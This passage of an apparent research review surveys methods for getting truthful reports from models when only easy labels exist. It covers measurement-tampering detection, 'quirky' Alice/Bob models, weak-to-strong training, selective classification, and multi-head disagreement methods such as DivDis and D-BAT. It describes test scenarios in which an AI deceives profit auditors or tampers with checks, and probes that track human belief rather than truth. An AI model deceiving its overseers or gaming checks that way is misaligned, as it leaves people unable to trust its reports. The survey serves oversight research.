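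The trusted programs use only 29 kinds of action, which never make all the checks pass when the diamond is gone. The untrusted programs use 76 more, some of which do. A detector that predicts whether all the checks pass and one that predicts whether the diamond is present agree on every trusted program, just as the human simulator and the direct translator agree on scenes that people understand. The researchers have to get the diamond detector without true labels for the untrusted programs.

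Detectors are scored on programs in which every check passes. A detector's score is the probability that it ranks a random program where the diamond is there above a random one where the diamond is gone. This is a form of AUROC, a common measure for classifiers. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1.

Four techniques beat simple baselines on the diamond programs. Roger and colleagues write in one place that none of the four came close to a detector trained on the true labels, but in their summary they write that all four did. A second dataset has stories about an AI system that must earn a certain profit and may deceive its auditors instead. A detector trained on true labels was almost perfect there, so the model's internal activity contained the necessary information. Yet classifiers trained on that activity using only the trusted stories scored well below 0.5, which is worse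 than chance, because they tended to rank successful deception above real success.

The most successful technique on the stories looked for signs of tampering. It learned these from cases where some checks passed and others failed, so it needs several independent measurements and some botched attempts at tampering. No technique made much progress on a third dataset, where the trusted examples were functions of at most four lines and the checks were software tests. The models also predicted the test results poorly on this dataset, so the techniques' failure is weaker evidence about which rule easy labels select.

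### Alice, Bob and the truth

In these datasets, a model may never have known where the diamond was. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, reduced this uncertainty by training their models on both right and wrong answers. They built 12 datasets and fine-tuned eight language models on each. The training label was correct when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and followed a fixed false rule when "Bob" appeared. In the addition dataset, Bob accepts a proposed sum only if its first digit is one too high, so for 27 + 35 he accepts 72 and rejects 62.

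The researchers then trained linear probes, which compute a weighted sum of the activity in one layer of the network. In the most demanding test, they trained a probe on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested it on the hardest quarter of Bob's. Two rules fit the training data, "report what is true" and "report what the model is about to output", but they give different answers when Bob is wrong.

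Mallen and colleagues measured success by the performance gap recovered:

$$\frac{\text{AUROC of the probe} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}.$$

A probe trained on Bob's labels scored 0.53 on average, which is the floor, and a probe trained on correct labels in Alice's prompts scored 0.87, which is the ceiling. The best probe used contrast pairs, two copies of a question that end in opposite answers. It scored 0.79, closing 75 per cent of the gap between floor and ceiling, as calculated from the unrounded scores.

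Two other methods find a direction in the activity without using labels. Contrast Consistent Search (CCS) looks for one that gives confident, opposite scores to the two halves of a contrast pair. Contrastive Representation Clustering (CRC) takes the direction in which the halves differ most. Both still need a few labels to decide which end of the direction means "true".

| Probe | Gap recovered, fitted on Alice's easy questions | Gap recovered, fitted on all questions |
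|---|---|---|
| Supervised, on contrast pairs | 75% | – |
| CCS | 54% | 15% |
| CRC | 54% | 36% |

Such methods are attractive because they can use hard questions without answers, but using those questions made the methods worse. Restricting the methods to easy questions helped, even though fitting them barely used the labels.

The averages combine very different results across subjects. The supervised probe recovered 92 per cent of the gap on whether a city is in the northern hemisphere, but 40 per cent on science questions. The choice of layer also mattered, as probes on middle layers tended to track the truth, while probes on later layers sometimes tracked what the model was about to output. Mallen and colleagues chose the earliest layer that did nearly as well as the best one on data like the training data. This criterion can be applied without hard labels, but they chose it after seeing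 how the layers did on questions with known answers.

### Copying a weaker teacher

So far the training labels have been correct. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, by Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, tests how far a strong model copies a teacher that makes mistakes. They had a small language model label questions, then trained a larger one on those labels. They also report the performance gap recovered, but here 0 per cent means the student is only as accurate as its teacher, and 100 per cent means it is as accurate as the same model trained on correct labels.

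On 22 standard language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On data for training ChatGPT's reward model, students usually recovered only about 10 per cent.

The students did copy some errors. Suppose the teacher is right on 70 questions out of 100 and the student agrees with it on 80. At most 70 of those agreements can be on questions the teacher got right, so the student must have copied at least 10 of the teacher's 30 mistakes. Burns and colleagues often found agreement above the teacher's accuracy. When the teacher was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy tended to rise early in training and then fall as it fitted the teacher's errors. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have added 15 percentage points to the gap recovered, but finding that moment required the true answers.

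Larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to copy them. *Explanation, Debate, Align* (2024) found the same trend for two more elaborate training methods. With plain fine-tuning, however, agreement stayed about the same as students got larger, so the trend may depend on the set-up.

Burns and colleagues reduced copying further by adding a loss term that rewards the student for confidence in its own answer, even when that answer contradicts the label. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median gap recovered from about 25 per cent to nearly 80. The term strengthens whichever answer the student already favours, so it should help when pretraining has made the truth easy to extract and do harm when the student favours a popular error. Burns and colleagues warn that their students benefited from pretraining on text by people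 who could do these tasks well. Knowledge that no person has written down may be harder to elicit.

### Training without human labels

These experiments used models that are now several generations old, and later work has moved towards methods that need no human labels. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), a model labels a set of questions by searching for labels that are logically consistent and that it can predict from one another. One test is to guess a blogger's gender from the text, which pretrained models do much better than people. Prompting a model with human labels failed to bring out its full ability on this task.

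The method depends on the intended concept already being prominent in the model. In another test, the researchers defined the better of two poems as the one that mentions the sun, but didn't tell the model. As they expected, the model did no better than guessing. This failure is harmless when the task is arbitrary, but a trainer who wants the truth has to hope that truth is the most prominent concept that fits.

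*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, by Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, tests whether reliable easy labels teach a model to track the truth, using two Llama 3.1 models. One method it tests is an easy-to-hard probe, trained on statements about which of two numbers is larger. When the researchers added a character to the prompt who agreed with one of two solutions to a mathematics problem, accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points for most methods. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points and a change of tense by less than 2, so the damage seems to depend on how prominent the distracting feature is.

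They also used comments from a fact-checking website, each labelled for accuracy and for political leaning, a feature they had not planted in the comments. When the prompt was about whether a comment was accurate, the predictions of every method except some ensembles of probes matched political leaning better than accuracy.

Easy labels did better at detecting malicious computer commands. When at least 99 per cent of the unlabelled training commands were safe, no unsupervised method achieved an AUROC above 0.75. The probe trained on number comparisons, which never used those commands, scored 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with the 8-billion-parameter model. The methods also failed to recognise questions without a factual answer, and were about as confident about political value judgements as about arithmetic.

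Canavan and colleagues conclude that no method they tested was reliable. They did not test fine-tuning or weak-to-strong training. Both models they used date from 2024, so the result doesn't settle what stronger models would do. Their warning that a method can follow the wrong feature without anyone noticing applies to any model.

### Are planted errors easier to see past?

The most encouraging figure, the 75 per cent for quirky models, comes from errors that researchers invented. Human errors are messier, and *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) treats them as a structured outcome of judgement and effort. It separates errors caused by ambiguous items, by an annotator's steady tendencies and by fluctuations within one person. Bob's errors come only from steady tendencies, which a single formula describes.

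This simplicity should make Bob's errors easier to copy. In an initial experiment, Burns and colleagues found that students generalised better when the teacher's errors were difficult to imitate. Erratic human mistakes may therefore be less dangerous than planted ones, but mistakes that many people make in the same way remain a concern.

The model learns those shared mistakes earlier than it learns Bob's. It learns Bob's rule at the end of training, when it already knows a great deal about the world. Learning the rule barely disturbs that knowledge, since a probe trained on correct labels scored 0.862 on Bob's hard questions and 0.867 on Alice's. Mallen and colleagues usually adjusted only a small set of added parameters, but that does not fully explain this result. When they retrained all the weights, the average gap recovered across probes fell only from 56 to 53 per cent. Popular misconceptions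 are in the pretraining text from the start, so a probe trained on easy questions may pick up common belief instead of the truth.

The quirky models hardly test this possibility, because a sum of two large numbers has no popular wrong answer that a model could have learned from the text it was trained on. The 75 per cent figure is good evidence that a probe trained on easy questions can follow something other than the model's output. It is much weaker evidence that the probe follows the truth when truth and common opinion differ.

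Where errors or distractions occur naturally, the results are worse. Clymer and colleagues' reward models favoured human misconceptions, and Canavan and colleagues' methods followed political leaning. Neither case is a clean comparison with Bob, though. The reward models had to judge whole responses and were trained by ordinary fine-tuning rather than probing. Canavan and colleagues' fact-checking task required knowledge of particular political claims, which an 8-billion-parameter model may not have had.

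A cleaner experiment would need questions that most people get wrong in the same way but that an independent record can answer. Researchers could train a model only on questions that people get right, then test it on the ones with shared mistakes and on equally hard ones where people's errors are scattered. If it failed mainly on the questions with shared mistakes, it would probably have learned common opinion. The blog task has the main features this experiment needs, since the true answer doesn't depend on an annotator's judgement and the model can do better than human labelers.

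## Can models trained to disagree show what easy data leave open?

Experiments that set common opinion against the truth need someone who already knows the answers to the hard questions. A trainer without those answers can still find out which questions the easy labels left open by keeping several rules that fit all the easy labels and comparing their answers on unlabeled hard inputs. If two rules give different answers to a question, the easy labels don't determine the answer.

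### Answering only where every consistent rule agrees

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) study the exact version in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*. The learner starts with a fixed class of rules and deletes every rule that gets a training label wrong. It then answers a new input if all the remaining rules agree on it, and otherwise abstains.

Suppose people agree that essays scoring 1 or less should fail and essays scoring 7 or more should pass. If the class of rules contains every possible cut-off, the rules that fit these essays have cut-offs between 1 and 7. They all pass an essay scoring 8 but disagree about one scoring 5, so the learner abstains on that essay. Gradient descent would have produced a cut-off of 4 and passed it.

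If the intended rule is in the class and all the training labels are correct, this learner never gives a wrong answer. It never deletes the intended rule, so when all the remaining rules give the same answer, that answer is correct. Unlike an Occam bound, this guarantee doesn't require the new input to come from the same source as the training examples, so it covers hard instances too. But a single wrong label can make the learner delete the intended rule, and then the guarantee no longer holds.

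El-Yaniv and Wiener also prove that no learner with the same guarantee can answer more often. Wherever this learner abstains, two remaining rules disagree, and either could be the intended one. A learner that answered anyway would be wrong if the intended rule were the one that disagreed with its answer.

The price is in how often the learner abstains. For a finite class *F* of yes-or-no rules and *m* training examples, with probability at least 1 − δ, the share of new inputs that it answers is at least

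$$1 - \frac{|F|\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{m}.$$

(If there are fewer possible inputs than rules, the number of possible inputs replaces |*F*|.) With 1,000 rules, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.01, the learner answers at least 93 per cent of new inputs. This part of the result assumes that the new inputs come from the same source as the training data. On hard instances, the learner may answer none of them.

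This formula contains the number of rules, whereas an Occam bound contains only its logarithm. For the roughly 10⁶⁰ descriptions of 200 bits, an Occam bound requires thousands of examples, while this formula could require more than 10⁶⁰. El-Yaniv and Wiener show that this dependence on the number of rules is real, using a class in which each rule labels a single input "yes" and all others "no". Each example labelled "no" eliminates only one rule, and every surviving rule still disagrees with the others about the input it labels "yes".

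If the class of rules is infinite, the learner may never answer. In one example, the inputs lie on two arcs that bulge towards each other, and the rules are straight lines. However many points have labels, a line can still separate a new point from its neighbours, so some rule that fits the labels gives that point the opposite answer. If the inputs instead come from a mixture of bell-shaped clusters, the share on which a learner with linear rules abstains shrinks towards zero as the number of training examples grows.

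With linear rules, the learner can also apply the method without listing every rule. It adds the new input to the training set with the label "yes" and checks whether any line fits, then does the same with "no". It abstains if both fits succeed. With a large neural network, both would nearly always succeed, because such a network can fit almost any label on one extra example. For every rule, the class would then contain another that agrees with it on the training data but gives the opposite answer on hard instances, so the learner would abstain on all of them.

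Wiener and El-Yaniv (2011), in *Agnostic Selective Classification*, drop the requirement that some rule in the class is perfect. Their learner matches the best rule in the class on the inputs it answers, and under certain conditions it abstains less as the data grow. But it requires finding the rule with the fewest training errors, which is computationally hard, so in practice they use an approximation.

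### Two heads on one network

The training methods below keep a few of the rules that fit the training data, not all of them. Training the same network several times isn't always enough to get different rules. In the grammar experiments, runs with different random seeds sometimes learned different rules, so retraining alone would have exposed the ambiguity. But when one feature is much simpler than the other, as with the handwritten digits stacked on photographs of vehicles, every run tends to use the simpler one.

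Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, present a method called DivDis that forces the rules apart. It trains one network with several heads, which are separate output layers on top of shared earlier layers. The loss has three parts:

$$\sum_i \mathcal{L}(f_i) \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{i\neq j} I(\hat{y}_i;\hat{y}_j) \;+\; \lambda_2 \sum_i \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\hat{y}_i)\,\|\,p(y)\big).$$

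The first part is the usual loss of each head *f<sub>i</sub>* on the labelled examples. The second is the mutual information between two heads' answers on unlabelled inputs, which measures how much one head's answer reveals about the other's. The third keeps each head's overall mix of answers close to an expected mix *p*(*y*), often the one in the training labels. Without this part, a head could give the same answer to every unlabelled input.

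Measuring disagreement by mutual information rules out a useless solution, in which one head reverses another's prediction on every unlabelled input. Those two heads would disagree completely while using the same feature. If each head outputs "yes" half the time, the mutual information is 1 bit when their predictions always match, 1 bit when they are always opposite, and 0 when they are unrelated. When digits and vehicles are paired at random in the unlabelled images, a digit rule and a vehicle rule give unrelated predictions, so their mutual information is 0, the minimum.

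In the second stage, Lee and colleagues rank the unlabelled inputs by how much the heads' predictions differ, ask for labels on the top ones, and keep the head that gets the most right. They usually used 16 labels, though one was enough on the digits and vehicles.

Their main test used photographs of birds. In training, every waterbird appeared in front of water and every landbird in front of land, while the unlabelled photographs also included the other two combinations. The table shows accuracy on the worst of the four combinations, with two models or heads in each case:

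| Method | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Two models trained independently | 34.8% |
| The same, then choosing one with labels | 36.0% |
| DivDis | 82.4% |

Choosing between the independent models barely helped, presumably because both relied mostly on the background. DivDis with four labels also beat two methods that added 128 labelled examples to ordinary training. On the digits and vehicles, DivDis scored over 75 per cent, while ordinary training did no better than guessing.

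A more realistic test used about 456,000 labelled images of tissue, some with tumours, and unlabelled images from a hospital not in the training set. DivDis scored 90.4 per cent, compared with 86.7 for the best alternative tested. It was weaker on photographs of celebrities, where the shortcut fails on some training examples. Its worst-group accuracy there was 55 per cent, while a method whose settings were tuned using group labels reached 81.

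### One model after another

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, train separate models in sequence. Their method, D-BAT, trains the first model in the ordinary way. The second model has to fit the same labels, but its loss also includes a penalty for agreeing with the first on each unlabelled input:

$$-\log\big(p_1(0)\,p_2(1) + p_1(1)\,p_2(0)\big),$$

where *p*₁(1) is the probability that the first model gives to "yes". The sum in brackets is the chance that the two models would disagree if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. If both are 99 per cent sure of "yes", this chance is about 2 per cent and the penalty is 3.9. If the second is 99 per cent sure of "no", the penalty is only 0.02. For questions with many possible answers, anything other than the first model's answer counts as disagreement.

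The method comes from a bound on the first model's error. Let *H* be the set of rules that fit the training data, and assume it includes the intended rule. The first model's error on the hard inputs is no larger than its greatest disagreement with any rule in *H* on those inputs. A second model trained to disagree as much as possible estimates this maximum without labels for the hard inputs. The bound is valid, but for a rich class it is usually 100 per cent because *H* contains the twin. In practice, training finds only some of the rules in *H*, so the measured disagreement may be lower than the true maximum.

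Pagliardini and colleagues prove that the method finds a second feature in a small example. Colour and shape both match the label in training, and the first model uses colour. If the unlabelled data include every combination of colour and shape, the best second model uses shape alone. They then tested D-BAT on six datasets, keeping the better of two models according to a validation set:

| Task | Ordinary training | D-BAT |
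|---|---|---|
| Digits whose colour matches the label in training | 12.3% | 90.2% |
| Digit stacked with an item of clothing | 52.9% | 94.8% |
| Digit stacked with a vehicle | 50.0% | 73.3% |
| Birds | 86.0% | 88.7% |
| Household and office objects | 50.4% | 51.1% |
| Tumours, new hospital | 80.3% | 93.1% |

The unlabelled inputs here came from the same source as the test data. The gains were usually smaller when the unlabelled inputs came from elsewhere. In the vehicle task, accuracy fell to 58.0 per cent when Pagliardini and colleagues used unlabelled inputs that paired digits with animals and other objects instead of cars and trucks. A trainer would therefore want unlabelled inputs of the same kind as the hard questions.

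They also tested whether disagreement within a group of models lowers confidence on unfamiliar inputs. They trained groups of four models on five classes of photographs, then showed them pictures of other things. Ordinary groups often gave an answer a probability above 0.9, while most of the D-BAT groups' probabilities were below 0.7. Accuracy on the familiar classes was almost the same, at 92 per cent for ordinary groups and 91.2 per cent for D-BAT groups.

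### Methods that need no hard inputs

Two other methods look for different rules using only the training examples. Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, compare models by their input gradients, which record how much a model's score changes when each part of the input changes slightly. For models *g<sub>i</sub>* and *g<sub>j</sub>*, the training loss adds

$$\lambda \sum_{i\neq j}\sum_{k} \nabla g_i(h_k)\cdot\nabla g_j(h_k),$$

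where *h<sub>k</sub>* is the *k*-th training example, or a list of features that an earlier network has computed from it. A digit rule responds only to changes in the digit and a vehicle rule only to changes in the vehicle, so the product of their gradients is zero. Two models with the same answer at a training example but different gradients also drift apart as the input moves away from it.

Teney and colleagues tested this on collages of four pictures, each enough to predict the label. They trained 32 ordinary models in each of five runs. Every model used the handwritten digit, and none did better than chance when only one of the other three pictures carried the answer. The new loss let models find patterns that ordinary training had ignored. It may need many models, since with only two it scored 33.4 per cent on the birds in Lee and colleagues' own implementation. Pagliardini and colleagues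 add that if the models share a fixed earlier network, none can recover a feature that the network has discarded.

Morwani and colleagues found that a small network often depends on only a few directions in its input. They therefore train one model, find the main directions in its first layer of weights, remove those directions from every input, and train a second model on what remains. In the family of datasets covered by their theory, the second model uses only the features that the first did not use.

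On real images, Morwani and colleagues took the model with fewer mistakes and measured what share of its mistakes the other model did not make. If one model makes 100 mistakes, the other makes 120 and they share 80, the figure is 20 per cent. On the birds, it was 2.9 per cent for two independently trained models and 14.5 per cent with the new method. On a two-class set of photographs, it rose from 3.9 to 21.2 per cent. In both cases, the models still shared most of their mistakes. Combining the two models made them more robust to random noise, but the researchers did not test them on harder questions or a changed background.

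Both methods look for rules that use different information in the training examples. They are less suited to rules that use the same information and give different answers only on hard inputs. Rule A, ordinary addition, and Rule B, which drops the fourth carry in a row, respond identically to a small change in a three-digit sum, so comparing their gradients there would show no difference. Removing directions also fails for the linear model that learned to ignore the thousands digits. Once the direction it uses is removed, no other linear rule fits the training sums, even though the training data did not constrain the weights on the thousands digits at all.

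### Three pairs of models for addition

Suppose training on three-digit sums has produced two models, and the trainer compares them on longer sums. Rule C gives whatever the hurried person would write, which we assume is 7,315 for the first sum below and 10,000 for the second. Rule N is a nonsense rule that gives the true sum when both numbers have at most three digits, and the true sum plus 1 otherwise.

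| Pair | 4,210 + 3,105 | 19,999 + 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 7,315 and 7,315 | 20,000 and 10,000 |
| B and C | 7,315 and 7,315 | 10,000 and 10,000 |
| B and N | 7,315 and 7,316 | 10,000 and 20,001 |

The method works with A and B. The models agree on the first sum, so the trainer can accept their answer, but they disagree on the second. The trainer then checks 19,999 + 1 on a calculator and, from the answer, selects A for every other sum. Looking for disagreements saves a lot of labelling here, because A and B differ on only about 7.5 per cent of pairs of numbers below 10,000. If the trainer labelled ten random pairs instead, there would be a 46 per cent chance that A and B agreed on all of them.

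With B and C, both models answer 10,000 to 19,999 + 1, so the trainer sees no warning and accepts the wrong answer. If the person had written 19,000 instead, the models would have disagreed and the trainer could have abstained, but no label would have helped to choose between them, since neither is right. Agreement guarantees a correct answer only if the intended rule is among those the trainer kept.

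B and N disagree on every longer sum, including those that B gets right. Abstaining on these would leave the trainer with only the easy sums, and the disagreements give no information about long carries. Asking for a label can also do harm, because if the trainer checks 4,210 + 3,105, the label selects B, which then wrongly gives 10,000 for 19,999 + 1.

D-BAT's loss favours the nonsense rule here. Suppose the first model is B and the unlabelled inputs are random pairs of numbers below 10,000. A disagrees with B on 7.5 per cent of them and N disagrees with B on 99 per cent, so N gets a much lower penalty for agreement. Whether training would find N depends on how easily the network can represent a rule that changes with the number of digits. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge in general terms that their method fails to find varied features when it is easier to tell the training inputs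 from the unlabelled ones than to find those features. Hard inputs are often easy to recognise, since they may be longer or contain more technical words.

### Which disagreements should count?

Unless some preference among rules excludes nonsense like N, every hard question will look undecided. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) prove in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* that requiring diversity isn't enough. For *n* unlabelled inputs with yes-or-no answers, there can be 2*n* − 1 rules that all fit the training data, with any two agreeing on at most half of the inputs and each right on at most half. If there are two inputs and the true answers are both "yes", the three rules could answer "yes, no", "no, yes" and "no, no". Any two agree on at most one input, and none gets both right.

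So the success of DivDis and D-BAT with only two models must come partly from something else. Benoit and colleagues found that the extra models still learn rules that come easily to the network, which suggests that the network's simplicity bias filters out most of the meaningless ones. The results also depend on the network, as they should if this is right. On the birds and on the household and office objects, replacing the best combination of architecture and pretraining with the second best lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 percentage points. No network was best on both datasets, and accuracy on ordinary photographs did not predict which would do well.

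Adding models did not make up for a worse network. Using one network, D-BAT had a worst-group accuracy of 57.1 per cent on the birds with two models, and the same accuracy with three, four or five. DivDis got worse with many heads, such as 64.

D-BAT and DivDis also make an implicit assumption about how often the intended rule and the shortcut agree on the unlabelled data. D-BAT trains the second model to disagree with the first everywhere, so it works best when the shortcut is wrong on every unlabelled input. DivDis trains the models to give unrelated answers, so it works best when the shortcut is right on half of them. Benoit and colleagues varied this proportion on the stacked digits and vehicles, and each method lost up to 30 percentage points of accuracy away from its best setting. For addition, A and B agree on more than 92 per cent of random four-digit pairs, which suits neither method.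 A trainer could select sums with four carries in a row, but would first have to suspect that long carries were the problem.

Another experiment changed the network and the unlabelled data together. Benoit and colleagues divided ten kinds of photograph into two groups of five and found two shortcuts, one that a plain multilayer network tended to learn and another that suited a convolutional network called ResNet18. They trained D-BAT only on images where both shortcuts gave the right answer, then used two sets of unlabelled images:

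| In the unlabelled images | Multilayer network | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|
| The multilayer network's shortcut is always wrong, the other is right half the time | 89.2% | 56.7% |
| ResNet18's shortcut is always wrong, the other is right half the time | 55.4% | 77.0% |

The labelled images were the same throughout. Each network did well only when its initial predictions were wrong on all the unlabelled images, so that disagreeing with them gave the right answers. To arrange this, a trainer would need to know which shortcut the network will learn and where that shortcut fails.

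An explicit simplicity prior doesn't remove the difficulty. The trainer could keep only rules whose descriptions are within some number of bits of the shortest consistent one. If A is the shortest and both B and N take 20 more bits, a limit of 10 bits excludes the nonsense rule N, but also B, which is a realistic mistake for a network to make. A limit of 30 bits keeps both. Weighting the rules instead of excluding them doesn't help either. If A starts with a million times the weight of B, a weighted vote is almost certain about 19,999 + 1, and B's different answer has almost no effect. The vote is then only as trustworthy as the prior, which comparing the rules was supposed to check.

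Pagliardini and colleagues say they aim to find a good rule among the few simplest, not necessarily the simplest of all. The relevant kind of simplicity here is how easily the network learns a rule, because B matters only if training could plausibly produce it. But the intended rule may not be among the few the network learns most easily, in which case no later step can select it.

### Choosing between heads when nobody can label the hard case

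Even if training produces the intended rule alongside a few others, the trainer still has to choose between them. Lee and colleagues note that this takes information beyond what the first stage used. Both they and Teney and colleagues usually assume that a few labelled test examples can supply it, but the trainer lacks such examples for the hardest questions.

A trainer can first look for the easiest input on which the heads disagree. A and B differ on 9,999 + 1, which is much easier to check than a sum with twenty digits. Even if the heads disagree on many questions that nobody can answer, a reliable label for one question on which they disagree may be enough to choose between them.

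This fails when the choice is between the truth and a model of the labeller, because the labeller's answer always matches that model's prediction. A label helps here only if it comes from a source whose mistakes differ from the labeller's, such as a calculator, a more careful expert or an event that later reveals the answer.

The labeller's answers might still be useful as evidence against a head. In Roger and colleagues' Python vaults, for example, the trainer knows in advance that one unwanted rule is to predict whether all the checks pass. The trainer can compare each head's predictions with the actual check results on the untrusted programs and reject a head that simply follows them. Similarly, people could answer the hard questions as best they can, and the trainer could be suspicious of a head that reproduces all their answers. But if those answers were right, a correct head would match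 them too, and rejecting it would leave the trainer with a worse rule. To use the comparison, the trainer needs an independent reason to think that people are often wrong on those questions.

Another option is to inspect the heads. Lee and colleagues used a visualisation method to highlight the parts of a single training image that influenced each head's answer. One head relied on the digit and the other on the vehicle, so anyone who knew that the task was to classify vehicles could choose the vehicle head without a new label. This works because the two rules depend on different parts of the image. A head that reports the truth about a vault and one that reports what people would believe may both use the same video and the same internal variables, in which case highlighting parts of the video would not tell them apart.

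Known properties of the intended rule can also expose errors without anyone knowing the right answer. For example, moving 1 from one number to the other shouldn't change their sum, so 19,999 + 1 and 20,000 + 0 must have the same answer. B gives 10,000 for the first and 20,000 for the second, so at least one answer is wrong. N passes this test, with 20,001 both times, but fails another because adding zero should leave a number unchanged. Such checks are much scarcer outside arithmetic. A model of human answers might also pass every check that people know to apply, as Christiano and colleagues argued about their more elaborate simulators.

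Finally, a trainer can keep all the heads rather than choose one, and carry out a plan only when every head approves it, as Christiano and colleagues recommended for the vault. How often this blocks a harmless plan depends on how the trainer produced the heads. If ten heads gave statistically independent answers on new plans, as DivDis's loss encourages, and each approved half of the plans, all ten would approve only about one plan in a thousand.
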